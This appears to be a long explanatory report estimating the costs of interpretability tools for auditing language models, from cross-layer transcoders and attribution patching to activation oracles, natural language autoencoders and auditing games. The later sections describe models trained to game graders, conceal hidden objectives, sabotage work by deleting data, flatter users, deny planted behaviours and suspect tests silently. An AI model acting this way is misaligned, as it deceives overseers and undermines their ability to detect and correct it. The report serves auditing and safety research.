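This formula requires a separate decoder from each layer to itself and to every later layer. The first layer's latents write to all L layers, the next layer's write to L − 1, and the last layer's write only to their own, so there are L + (L − 1) + … + 1 = L(L+1)/2 decoders. The table compares a CLT with a set of separate transcoders, using the same assumptions as before: 16 latents per layer for each number in the activation, 8 billion tokens, 40% utilization and $2.74 per GPU-hour.

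| | Gemma 2 2B | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 61 | 80 |
| Decoders, separate transcoders | 26 | 61 | 80 |
| Decoders, CLT | 351 | 1,891 | 3,240 |
| Training cost, separate transcoders | $400 | $9,200 | $15,700 |
| Training cost, CLT | $2,900 | $147,000 | $326,000 |

With m latents per layer, each encoder and each decoder has d × m parameters. A CLT has L encoders and L(L+1)/2 decoders, for a total of L(L+3)/2, while separate transcoders have 2L in total. The CLT therefore has (L+3)/4 times as many parameters, which is about 7 times as many at 26 layers and 16 times as many at 61. Training compute rises by the same factor.

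Anthropic's estimates agree with this count. For Gemma 2 2B, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million total latents on 1 billion tokens takes 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and the formula gives 4.0 × 10²⁰. For the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million latents and 3 billion tokens, they estimate 6.9 × 10²¹, and the formula gives 7.3 × 10²¹. At the price used here, the two runs would cost about $720 and $13,000.

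CLT compute grows with the square of the number of layers, but layer count grows much more slowly than parameter count (N). If developers scale depth and width in the same proportion, a model with ten times the parameters has only about 2.2 times the layers. With k and the number of tokens fixed, CLT compute then grows as N^1.33, more slowly than training compute, which grows as N². Some very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, have only 61 layers, fewer than Llama-3.3 70B.

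The comparison also assumes that a CLT needs as many latents per layer as separate transcoders do, but it probably needs fewer, since one latent can replace several copies in different layers. Ameisen and colleagues found that, for the same training compute, CLTs did better than separate transcoders on some measures and about equally well on others. An auditor with a fixed compute budget and enough memory can therefore choose a CLT with fewer latents without obviously losing anything.

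### Why memory becomes the harder limit

Google DeepMind faced this growth when it built a successor to Gemma Scope for its Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that naive FLOPs and parameter counts both grow with the square of the number of layers. The team made effective FLOPs grow roughly linearly by using a variant of the code described earlier, which skips multiplications by zero. This works especially well for CLTs because most of their arithmetic is in the decoders, where only the few active latents matter.

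Anthropic hadn't used such code when it published its method, but Ameisen and colleagues estimate that the code could cut a CLT's FLOPs by a factor of up to L/2. For DeepSeek-V3, L/2 is about 30, which would reduce the $147,000 in the table to roughly $5,000.

Skipping zeros doesn't save memory, because any latent might be active on the next token. A CLT for DeepSeek-V3 with the settings in the table would have 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as the model itself. At two bytes each, they would fill 40 H100s. Training usually requires at least three more numbers per parameter (a gradient and two running averages), so the CLT would need at least about 160 chips from the start. A transcoder for one layer has only 1.6 billion parameters and fits on a single chip, so an auditor could train all 61 one after another on one rented machine.

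McDougall and colleagues split the decoders across many devices to handle the parameters, so the devices have to exchange partial results constantly. Ameisen and colleagues report that in Anthropic's training program, a cross-layer transcoder does the same arithmetic per chip as a set of separate transcoders but needs L times as much network bandwidth, where L is the number of layers.

Google DeepMind trained full CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, it trained crosscoders on four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model. Each latent writes only to its own layer and later ones, so four layers need 10 decoders. A full CLT for the 27B model, which has 62 layers, would need 1,953 decoders. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the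 project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first Gemma Scope, and trained over 1 trillion parameters.

Academic groups have worked at the small end of this range. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT for Llama-3.2 1B using the open-source library they describe in *CLT-Forge*. The CLT has 65,536 latents at each of the model's 16 layers and about 20 billion parameters in total. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, which is 136 GPU-hours, or about $370. The formula gives only about 25 GPU-hours at 40% utilization. Moving data between chips and from disk may account for much of the gap, and an auditor should probably budget several times the theoretical figure for a CLT.

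The library also switches to sparse arithmetic during training, once so few latents are active that this is faster. This threshold rises from about 20 active latents to about 100 as the dictionary gets wider, so the switch comes sooner for wide dictionaries. Draye and colleagues stored each activation at one byte per number and compressed the files, which reduced the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. The lower precision added a reconstruction error of 12.5%. They still list the resources needed to train and analyse CLTs among the method's main limitations.

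### Reusing dictionaries

An auditor can sometimes build a multi-layer tool from existing single-layer dictionaries instead of starting from random numbers. When McDougall and colleagues did this, joining the dictionaries produced many duplicate latents, so they went through the layers in order. Each time they picked a latent, they removed the most similar ones from later layers. They then trained the combined tool, starting with many active latents per token and lowering the number over 50,000 steps. At the end of training, a crosscoder's latents were still fairly similar to their starting values, which suggests that training the single-layer dictionaries had already produced much of the final result.

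McDougall and colleagues also reused dictionaries between model versions. Developers usually train a base model on general text, then train it further to act as a chat assistant. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, the team fine-tuned the base models' dictionaries on conversations that combined real users' prompts from public collections with replies generated by Gemma. Starting from the base models' dictionaries made training converge faster and let researchers compare a latent before and after chat training.

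This reduces the one-off compute that auditors need for each new version of a model. The saving depends on how closely the versions are related. When a developer fine-tunes the same base model again, most of the old latents probably still fit, but a successor trained from scratch needs new dictionaries.

An auditor who only wants to know what changed between two related versions of a model has a cheaper option. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses transcoders to capture the difference between a model and its reasoning-trained version. For a 28-layer model with 7.6 billion parameters, it estimates that training on 380 million tokens takes 9.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for ordinary transcoders with about 8,000 latents at every layer, and 4.8 × 10¹⁹ for adapters of the same width. The adapters need more compute because the full method also runs both models forwards and backwards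 during training. Even so, they take only about 33 GPU-hours, or $90. An auditor who has already examined one version thoroughly could afford to repeat this for every update.

### Drawing a graph for one prompt

Anthropic built its CLTs for circuit tracing, its method for explaining individual answers. The researchers first substitute the CLT for all the MLPs, which gives a "replacement model" made of latents. With the largest CLT for an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so that easy tokens didn't inflate the score.

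For a given prompt, the researchers then correct the copy by adding an error term at every layer and token, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's prediction. They also freeze the attention patterns. The corrected copy produces exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, and each latent's direct effect on later ones is linear.

The next step is to build what Ameisen and colleagues call an attribution graph. A backward pass from the output token calculates how much each earlier latent contributed to it. Another backward pass for each active latent then calculates the contributions it received from earlier latents, the prompt's tokens and error terms. The strength of a connection is the source latent's activation multiplied by its weight on the target. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a pruning program removes the least influential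 ones. With the researchers' usual settings, pruning leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the connections, and the graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a CLT with 30 million latents to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, a group of latents for Dallas activated a group for Texas, which combined with "capital" to produce Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence for the intermediate Texas step because the swap changed the original model and not just the copy.

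A graph takes little compute for a short prompt. About a hundred latents are active for each token, so a 50-token prompt needs around 5,000 backward passes, each taking at most about 2N FLOPs per token. For a model the size of Llama-3.3 70B, the graph would take up to 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or about a minute and a half on one H100. Longer prompts have more active latents, and each backward pass covers more tokens, so the compute grows with the square of the prompt's length. A 2,000-token transcript would take up to 39 GPU-hours, or about $107. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes avoid most of this compute by computing only the connections of the most influential latents.

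People's time was the larger expense in 2025. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that each circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, an auditor needs about four times those few hours for each answer explained. Even a successful graph covers only a small part of what the model did.

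Later work has made the method easier to use. Anthropic released its tools for open models in May 2025, and Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe re-implementations by several groups for models of up to 4 billion parameters, such as Qwen3-4B. The original graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they can't show why the model attended to one word and not another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to cover this.

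The biggest change is that language models now help interpret the graphs. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model sort latents into groups based on their descriptions, which researchers had previously done by hand. Its groups scored as high on automatic measures of interpretability as those of human annotators. It found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts similar to the Dallas question. The model also annotated 1,000 graphs for Wikipedia text, and another model selected the ones that deserved a person's attention. *ADAG* (2026) automates the interpretation in a similar way and adds a check of the explanations by a language model.

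An auditor can now examine far more graphs for the same wages, but it is less clear that they can explain a larger share of prompts. The researchers knew which step to look for in the capitals test, whereas an auditor searching for a hidden motive would not. Automatic grouping also can't supply latents that the CLT never learned. The one-in-four figure dates from March 2025.

CLTs can also misrepresent how the model reaches an answer. Because an early latent can write directly to a late layer, a CLT can imitate a calculation that the model does in several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The sparsity penalty encourages this whenever the shortcuts need fewer latents. The graph then reaches the right answer through steps the model didn't take. For this reason, Anthropic's researchers treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by intervening in the real model.

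### Testing causes one activation at a time

Activation patching is the standard way to make such an intervention, and it needs no dictionary. The auditor starts with two prompts that differ in one respect. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, used one that gives the city as Barcelona and asks for the country, and another that gives Beijing. The test then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the Beijing prompt and save its activations.
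2. Run it on the Barcelona prompt and record how strongly it favours "Spain".
3. Pick one component at one token, such as the MLP of layer 12 at the city's name. Run the Barcelona prompt again, but replace that component's activation with the one saved from Beijing.
4. Measure how much the preference for "Spain" changed. A large drop means that this component carried information the answer depended on.
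5. Repeat for the next component.

Each repetition takes a full forward pass, so the number of passes is the number of components times the number of tokens. Kramár and colleagues give the example of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model from 2022. A component can be a whole layer, one of the 64 parallel attention heads in each layer, or a neuron (a single number inside an MLP). On a 1,024-token prompt, Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neurons to test, counting each token position separately. One forward pass takes 2 × 70 billion × 1,024 = 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, which gives these compute requirements for a single pair of prompts.

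| Component | Forward passes | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 82,000 | 8 | $22 |
| Attention heads | 5.2 million | 520 | $1,400 |
| Neurons | 2.7 billion | 269,000 | $740,000 |

Testing every neuron would take about two-thirds as much computation as training Chinchilla did. Doubling the number of layers at the same width would quadruple the computation, because a deeper model has more components to patch and takes longer to run each time. Each rerun could start at the patched layer and token, since nothing before them changes. That would save about three-quarters of the computation on average, but the total would still grow with the square of the depth.

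### Replacing the reruns with a gradient

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Suppose that a component's activation is a on the Barcelona prompt and a + δ on the Beijing prompt, and let M be the model's preference for "Spain". Activation patching measures M(a + δ) − M(a) directly. Attribution patching approximates it as

δ · ∇M(a),

where ∇M(a) is the gradient, which shows how fast M changes as the activation changes. One backward pass gives the gradient for every component at every token. The method needs two forward passes to get the activations for both prompts, and one backward pass.

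For Chinchilla, the three passes cover all 2.7 billion neurons. They take about 4.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, or about one second on an H100, and cost less than a tenth of a cent. The compute grows in proportion to the model's size and the prompt's length, so doubling the number of layers doubles the time.

The approximation treats the model's response as linear, and Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which it misses important components. The first is saturated attention. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes make almost no difference, so the gradient is close to zero even though a full replacement might move the attention elsewhere. The second is cancellation. A component can push the answer one way directly and the opposite way through later layers. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in either can make the estimate far too small.

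They proposed a fix for each. For saturated attention, they recalculate the attention pattern exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it, which takes less than two extra forward passes. For cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer with the gradient through that layer blocked, then average the sizes of the estimates. Compute then grows with the square of the depth again, but from a very low base. For an 80-layer model like Chinchilla, the 80 backward passes take about half a minute on an H100 and cost around two cents.

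The recommended next step is to rank the components by their estimates and patch the top ones properly, which removes false alarms. Patching the top 1,024 neurons in the Chinchilla example would cost about 28 cents, compared with $740,000 for all of them. This still misses components that the estimate wrongly ranked low. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be. They tested their methods on models of up to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, and the fixes improved it further.

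### How good are the estimates now?

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the raw estimates with exact patching in models from five families, and its results suggest that the estimates are less accurate than their popularity implies. On Llama-3.1 8B, for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, the average error was about 20% of the range of true effects on two tasks and 53% on a test of factual recall. In GPT-2, the estimate for one head was less than a quarter of its true effect, which moved it from 7th place to 27th, so an auditor who checked only the top 20 heads would have missed it.

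They trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to a change, and not to the patched component itself. A straight line ignores curvature, so they add the next term of the expansion:

δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H describes how the gradient itself changes. Correcting for the component's own curvature made the estimates worse than leaving them alone, because it had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole network. With the network-wide term, the error in identifying the right name in a sentence, one of the easier Llama tasks, fell from 20% to 8%. It fell to under 4% when they applied the correction in five smaller steps. On factual recall it hardly helped, and the error stayed near 50%.

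The correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task on the models with 8 billion or more parameters. Zhang and Wang compare this with about 25 GPU-days, or roughly $1,600, for Integrated Gradients, an older method that averages the gradient at many points between the two activations. Exact patching is the more relevant comparison for an auditor. By their count, the correction takes two backward passes per attention head and prompt, while an exact patch takes one forward pass. Patching a list of suspect heads directly should therefore take no more compute than the correction, and it leaves no approximation error.

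In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed that, on a given prompt, the estimates for many components tend to be off in the same direction. Their method, GUIDED-AP, starts by exactly patching a small sample of components in each layer, including some with high estimates and some with low ones. It then adds the median error in this sample to the estimates for all the components it doesn't patch. It uses the rest of its budget of 256 patches per layer on the components with the largest estimates.

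On Gemma 2 9B, this gave 17% to 26% less error than spending the same running time only on the largest estimates, and less error than the curvature corrections at the settings tested. On Qwen3-32B, where 256 patches cover just 1% of a layer's neurons, the gain was 14% to 18%. GUIDED-AP took 3.5 to 6.5 seconds per layer on that model, so covering all 64 layers would take roughly four to seven minutes per prompt. With a fixed number of patches per layer, running time still grows with the square of the depth because each patch reruns the model, but this is not an obstacle at these speeds.

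The gains are less dependable when an auditor reuses corrections from one set of prompts on another. Corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual questions, but the same approach raised the error by 52% on a different task with Qwen2.5 7B. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, where such corrections help, they save more compute than it takes to learn them only after 500 to 2,700 prompts, which is more than many audits would run for a single behaviour.

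All these experiments use short prompts with a known right answer and a natural counterpart, like Barcelona and Beijing. An auditor who suspects a model of hiding something has to construct a matching prompt on which the model has nothing to hide, and the result depends on how well the two prompts match. Each estimate also covers only one component, so accurate scores don't guarantee that the top-scoring components together explain the behaviour.

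### Circuits without a dictionary

Attribution takes so little compute, even for billions of neurons, that an auditor might be able to trace circuits without training a CLT. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found circuits of neurons that were as small, and as faithful to the model's behaviour, as circuits of SAE latents. This challenges the usual objection that neuron circuits would be large, though they may still be hard to read, since single neurons rarely have one clear meaning. The paper also repeated one of Anthropic's CLT case studies using the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, with similar results.

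Using raw neurons removes the L(L+1)/2 decoders, the cluster needed to hold them and the error terms that cover a dictionary's mistakes. The same analysis also works on every new version of a model without retraining anything. Ameisen and colleagues expected graphs of raw neurons to give plenty of interesting results, but they preferred CLTs because the graphs are simpler and easier to interpret. Neurons may therefore reduce the work of training but add to the work of reading the graphs. For a model with 61 layers, it would make sense to try neurons first and train a CLT only if the neuron circuits are unreadable. The neuron-based replication used a 32-layer model, so we don't yet know whether neuron circuits stay small in a frontier model.

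## What does it cost to turn internal findings into evidence a person can read?

Readers can't understand a graph or a list of active latents until the latents have labels. At five minutes each, a person would need 125,000 hours, or about 60 working years, to label 1.5 million latents, so auditors have to leave most of the labeling to language models.

### Labelling a dictionary

In July 2024 EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published a method for describing latents in words and listed its prices. A language model reads texts on which a latent was active, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a short description. A model then uses that description to make predictions about new texts. In one test, called detection, it sees five passages at a time and picks the ones that activate the latent. In another, called fuzzing, some passages have the wrong tokens marked, and it picks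 the ones marked correctly. In simulation, an older method, the model guesses an activation for every token, which takes about 30 times as much input.

| Labelling method | 1.5 million latents | Per latent |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods, 2024 | about $200,000 | 13 cents |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, July 2024 | $8,500 | 0.6 cents |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | $1,300 | 0.09 cents |
| A 70-billion-parameter model on rented H100s, October 2026 (calculated here) | $710 | 0.05 cents |

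The last row uses EleutherAI's token counts, which come to about 1,780 tokens per latent for one description and one scoring call. At 140 billion FLOPs per token, a million latents take about 173 GPU-hours, or $475. EleutherAI's timings on an older chip suggest the real figure could be about twice that.

These prices cover very little scoring. EleutherAI's price list implies that the $8,500 covers a single batch of five passages per latent, whereas its full test uses 70 passages for detection and 70 for fuzzing. At the listed price, the full test would have raised the Claude total to about $112,000. However, only about 53 of the 778 tokens in each scoring prompt change from one prompt to the next. A labeller that reuses the computation for the rest could run the full test on a million latents for about $750 at October 2026 prices, compared with $6,200 without reuse.

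Labelling 131,072 latents at each of Llama-3.3 70B's 80 layers costs about $5,000 with the quick score and $8,000 with the full test. Training the dictionaries costs $17,000. With k and the number of training tokens fixed, the number of latents grows only as N^(2/3), where N is model size, so labelling becomes a smaller share of the total cost for larger models. An auditor can also wait and label only the latents that appear in suspicious transcripts.

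The quality of the labels is harder to judge than their price. EleutherAI found the models' descriptions similar to 35 that one of its researchers wrote by hand. But the detection test can miss labels that are too broad. For example, if a latent activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word stop" is too broad, yet it would do well on the test because randomly chosen passages rarely contain the word. When EleutherAI asked a model to write new sentences from 300 labels, the sentences for a significant share of the labels didn't activate the corresponding latent.

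Some latents are also hard to interpret from the text that activates them. One that EleutherAI examined was active on assorted function words and punctuation. The labelling model could explain it only when shown the next tokens the latent made more likely, such as "her" and "she". An auditor is likely to care about latents of this kind because they affect what the model does, so the labeller should probably get both the activating text and the tokens each latent promotes.

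Labelling the model's own neurons avoids training a dictionary. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons partly by their automated descriptions. Those neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Llama-3.3 70B has about 2.3 million neurons, which would cost about $1,100 to label with the quick score. DeepSeek-V3 has about 31 million because of its many experts, and labelling them would cost about $15,000. Outsiders don't know whether any of this applies to models whose design the developer keeps secret, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine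 the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

### Asking questions about activations

Newer tools produce sentences instead of a list of parts. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them, such as "Is the model aware that this is a test?" *Activation Oracles* (2025) proposes a general-purpose version that should handle questions very different from those in its training.

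The oracle is a copy of the audited model with a small set of extra weights. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, which the auditor replaces with activations. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the usual training data has three parts: conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the text just before or after the passage that produced the activations. Ordinary web text provides unlimited examples for the prediction task.

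That exercise also suggests why oracles are hard to evaluate. An oracle might reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that text alone, so its answers could be correct without telling the auditor more than the transcript would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes better training conversations, activations from several layers and positions, and text that the audited model wrote itself, but predicts that these will solve only part of the problem.

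Oracles can also fail to report a concept that an activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines these blind spots for particular concepts. An answer of "no deception" is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

### Translating activations without a question

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the audited model together. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a text z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimizes

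‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. This resembles an SAE with a paragraph of English in place of the list of latents.

The formula doesn't require the paragraph to make sense to a person, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. This gives an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8 by rewarding the verbalizer for texts that lead to good reconstructions. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. With the summaries, paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

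The reinforcement learning for one layer of Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on sixteen H100s, which is 576 GPU-hours, or about $1,600. If the compute grows in proportion to N, Llama-3.3 70B would need about $4,100. Memory is a bigger obstacle for very large models. Training every weight of both copies for DeepSeek-V3 would require at least 110 H100s, on the assumptions used earlier for cross-layer transcoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the method may be prohibitively expensive at frontier scale, although Anthropic has used it on Claude Opus 4.6. They also report that an NLA transfers well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they didn't study this carefully.

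An audit may need NLAs trained on more than one layer. One test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its grading system. The output of an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned those flaws. The output of NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned its individual habits, but not the grading flaws behind them.

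### What a reading costs

The NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so translating every token in a 2,000-token transcript requires generating about a million tokens. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) describe as preliminary work, uses a single table of weights per layer to show which words an activation relates to. It produces words rather than sentences, but takes roughly 30,000 times less compute than an NLA.

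The table gives calculated costs for reading a million 2,000-token transcripts at one layer of Llama-3.3 70B. It assumes 40% utilization for processing text and 20% for generating it.

| Step | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model to get activations | 194 | $530 |
| SAE with 131,072 latents, already labelled | 3 | $8 |
| J++ lens | 3 | $8 |
| Activation oracle, one question about each transcript | 210 | $570 |
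| NLA, 50 tokens from each transcript | 4,900 | $13,000 |
| NLA, every token | 194,000 | $530,000 |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say translating every token becomes impractical once a transcript exceeds about ten thousand tokens. On the assumptions in the table, translating ten thousand tokens costs under $3 for Llama-3.3 70B, so the difficulty probably has more to do with time and larger models than with money. It also produces five million tokens of explanation, which nobody would read in full.

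Translating only a sample of tokens takes much less compute but can miss short passages. To measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so, the team translated 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as suspicious if any explanation mentioned being evaluated. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. It also flagged two of 50 transcripts from real coding work, both about designing evaluations. But in a scenario that tested whether the model would resort to blackmail, where the relevant remarks were a small part of a long response, the NLA's explanations showed less suspicion than the model had written openly. If the evidence takes up 1% of the tokens, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of missing it.

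### How often the translations are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLA explanations make false claims at a substantial rate, which more training didn't reduce. Claims about the general theme are right more often than claims about details. For example, one explanation of a text on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. However, the team could check only claims about the text, and the error rate may be different for claims about what the model was thinking, which matter most to an auditor.

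Activation oracles have similar problems. The team also trained some of its own with a simple recipe, and their scores changed by up to 10% when the team reworded the question. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle produced a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. Leading questions make such errors harder to spot because the oracle can give a plausible answer that fits the question.

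An auditor can check an NLA explanation by intervening in the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the explanation mentioned the rabbit in advance. The researchers changed the explanation to describe a mouse, converted both versions back to activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time. In another case, Claude ignored a rigged calculator that returned 492 and reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this. It seems sensible for auditors, too, to use explanations to find a hypothesis and a more resource-intensive method to test it.

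### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work and now favouring research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar shift that Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a year earlier.

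Part of the reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic also increasingly needs to investigate why its models misbehaved in particular incidents. The company now runs production monitors built on translation tools, but the team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

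A team with far more compute than any outside auditor no longer prioritizes complete dictionaries. An auditor who follows its lead can expect to spend less on training interpretability tools and more on checking what they produce.

### Evidence that someone else can check

Readable output makes internal evidence easy to cite, even when it is irrelevant. Yoo (2026) tested this in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, using 60 passages from AI laws and governance documents. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, acted as the auditor and wrote a report on each passage under each of ten conditions, 600 reports in all. The conditions differed only in the evidence the auditor received. In some it received notes on the passage itself, and in others it received internal evidence from Gemma 2 2B, such as labelled SAE latents. In a control condition, Yoo secretly supplied internal evidence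 from a different passage.

Five human reviewers took part in the checking, which included writing reference answers and scoring 240 reports from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better except for misuse, which covers overreading evidence or relying on irrelevant evidence.

| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
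| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Reports with genuine internal evidence cited about ten entries each, and those with the wrong evidence cited almost as many. In the control condition, 39 of the 60 reports scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. Only three of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. A reader who checked only whether the conclusions sounded right would have accepted many of these reports.

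The experiment shows little about whether internal evidence helps to audit a model, because the answers were all in the passages. Its auditor was also far weaker than the best models of 2026, which might have noticed the mismatch. Still, the control takes little compute to copy. An auditor can give its report-writing model evidence from another case and see whether the findings or the stated confidence change.

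Each SAE entry in Yoo's packages records the layer, the latent's number, how strongly it activated, the token where it peaked, the surrounding text, the model and the SAE release, so a second auditor with the same access could reproduce the observation. An audit report should also give each label's score and any intervention that tested the claim. NLA explanations need more documentation because the verbalizer samples its words at random and can describe the same activation differently each time. The report should state which tokens the auditor translated, how many explanations it drew for each, and how it decided what counted as a finding.

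### The work left for people

Language models can write the labels, search the translations and draft the report, but people still have to check their work. For the study of suspected tests, two of the NLA researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic grader 97% of the time. If each explanation takes two minutes to grade, paying two people $100 an hour to grade them all would cost about $1,200, not far below the $1,600 for training the Gemma NLA. This cost doesn't depend on the size of the model, but it recurs whenever the auditor needs a grader for a new behaviour.

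Following up a finding can take much longer. In 2025, for example, each circuit took hours of human effort. Someone also has to check that the cited evidence matches the claim. Checking 60 reports with ten citations each, at five minutes per citation, would take 50 hours and cost $5,000 at the same rate.

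## Does looking inside a model find more than testing its behaviour for the same money?

Auditors can do a good deal without any of the tools priced so far, by questioning the model, putting it in staged situations and reading the transcripts. Internal tools are worth their price only if they find flaws that this kind of testing misses. Researchers check this with model organisms, which are models trained to have a hidden flaw. Because the researchers know the flaw, they can count how often an auditor finds it with and without a given tool.

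### The first auditing games

The best-known evidence for internal access comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to please the automated grader used in its training and to conceal this aim. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026), all with access to its weights and training data. The fourth could only send it prompts and failed. This comparison rests on a single prompt-only team, and it can't separate the value of looking inside the model from the value of reading its training data.

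A human team can play such a game only once, so Anthropic reran it with AI agents, which can start fresh any number of times. According to *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools found the hidden aim in 13% of runs. Pooling the findings of many parallel agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. The researchers had developed the agent on this game, so these rates may overstate its ability.

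Behavioural testing can work well when the model isn't hiding anything, as a later game at Anthropic shows. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. One researcher, given two hours to review the results, classified all five models correctly.

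On its own, the automated agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had found incriminating transcripts for the other two, but they were lost in averages over thousands of conversations. Adding two hours of an expert's time was enough to catch them, and that costs little compared with most of the internal tools. However, nobody had trained these models to conceal the sabotage, and one of them wrote about its hidden goal in its reasoning.

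### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues varied how strongly models were trained to conceal a planted behaviour. They trained each copy of Llama-3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on documents that describe it and others on conversations that demonstrate it. Then they trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, either by having them imitate evasive answers or with a stronger method that also penalized admissions. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

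The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if at least one was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

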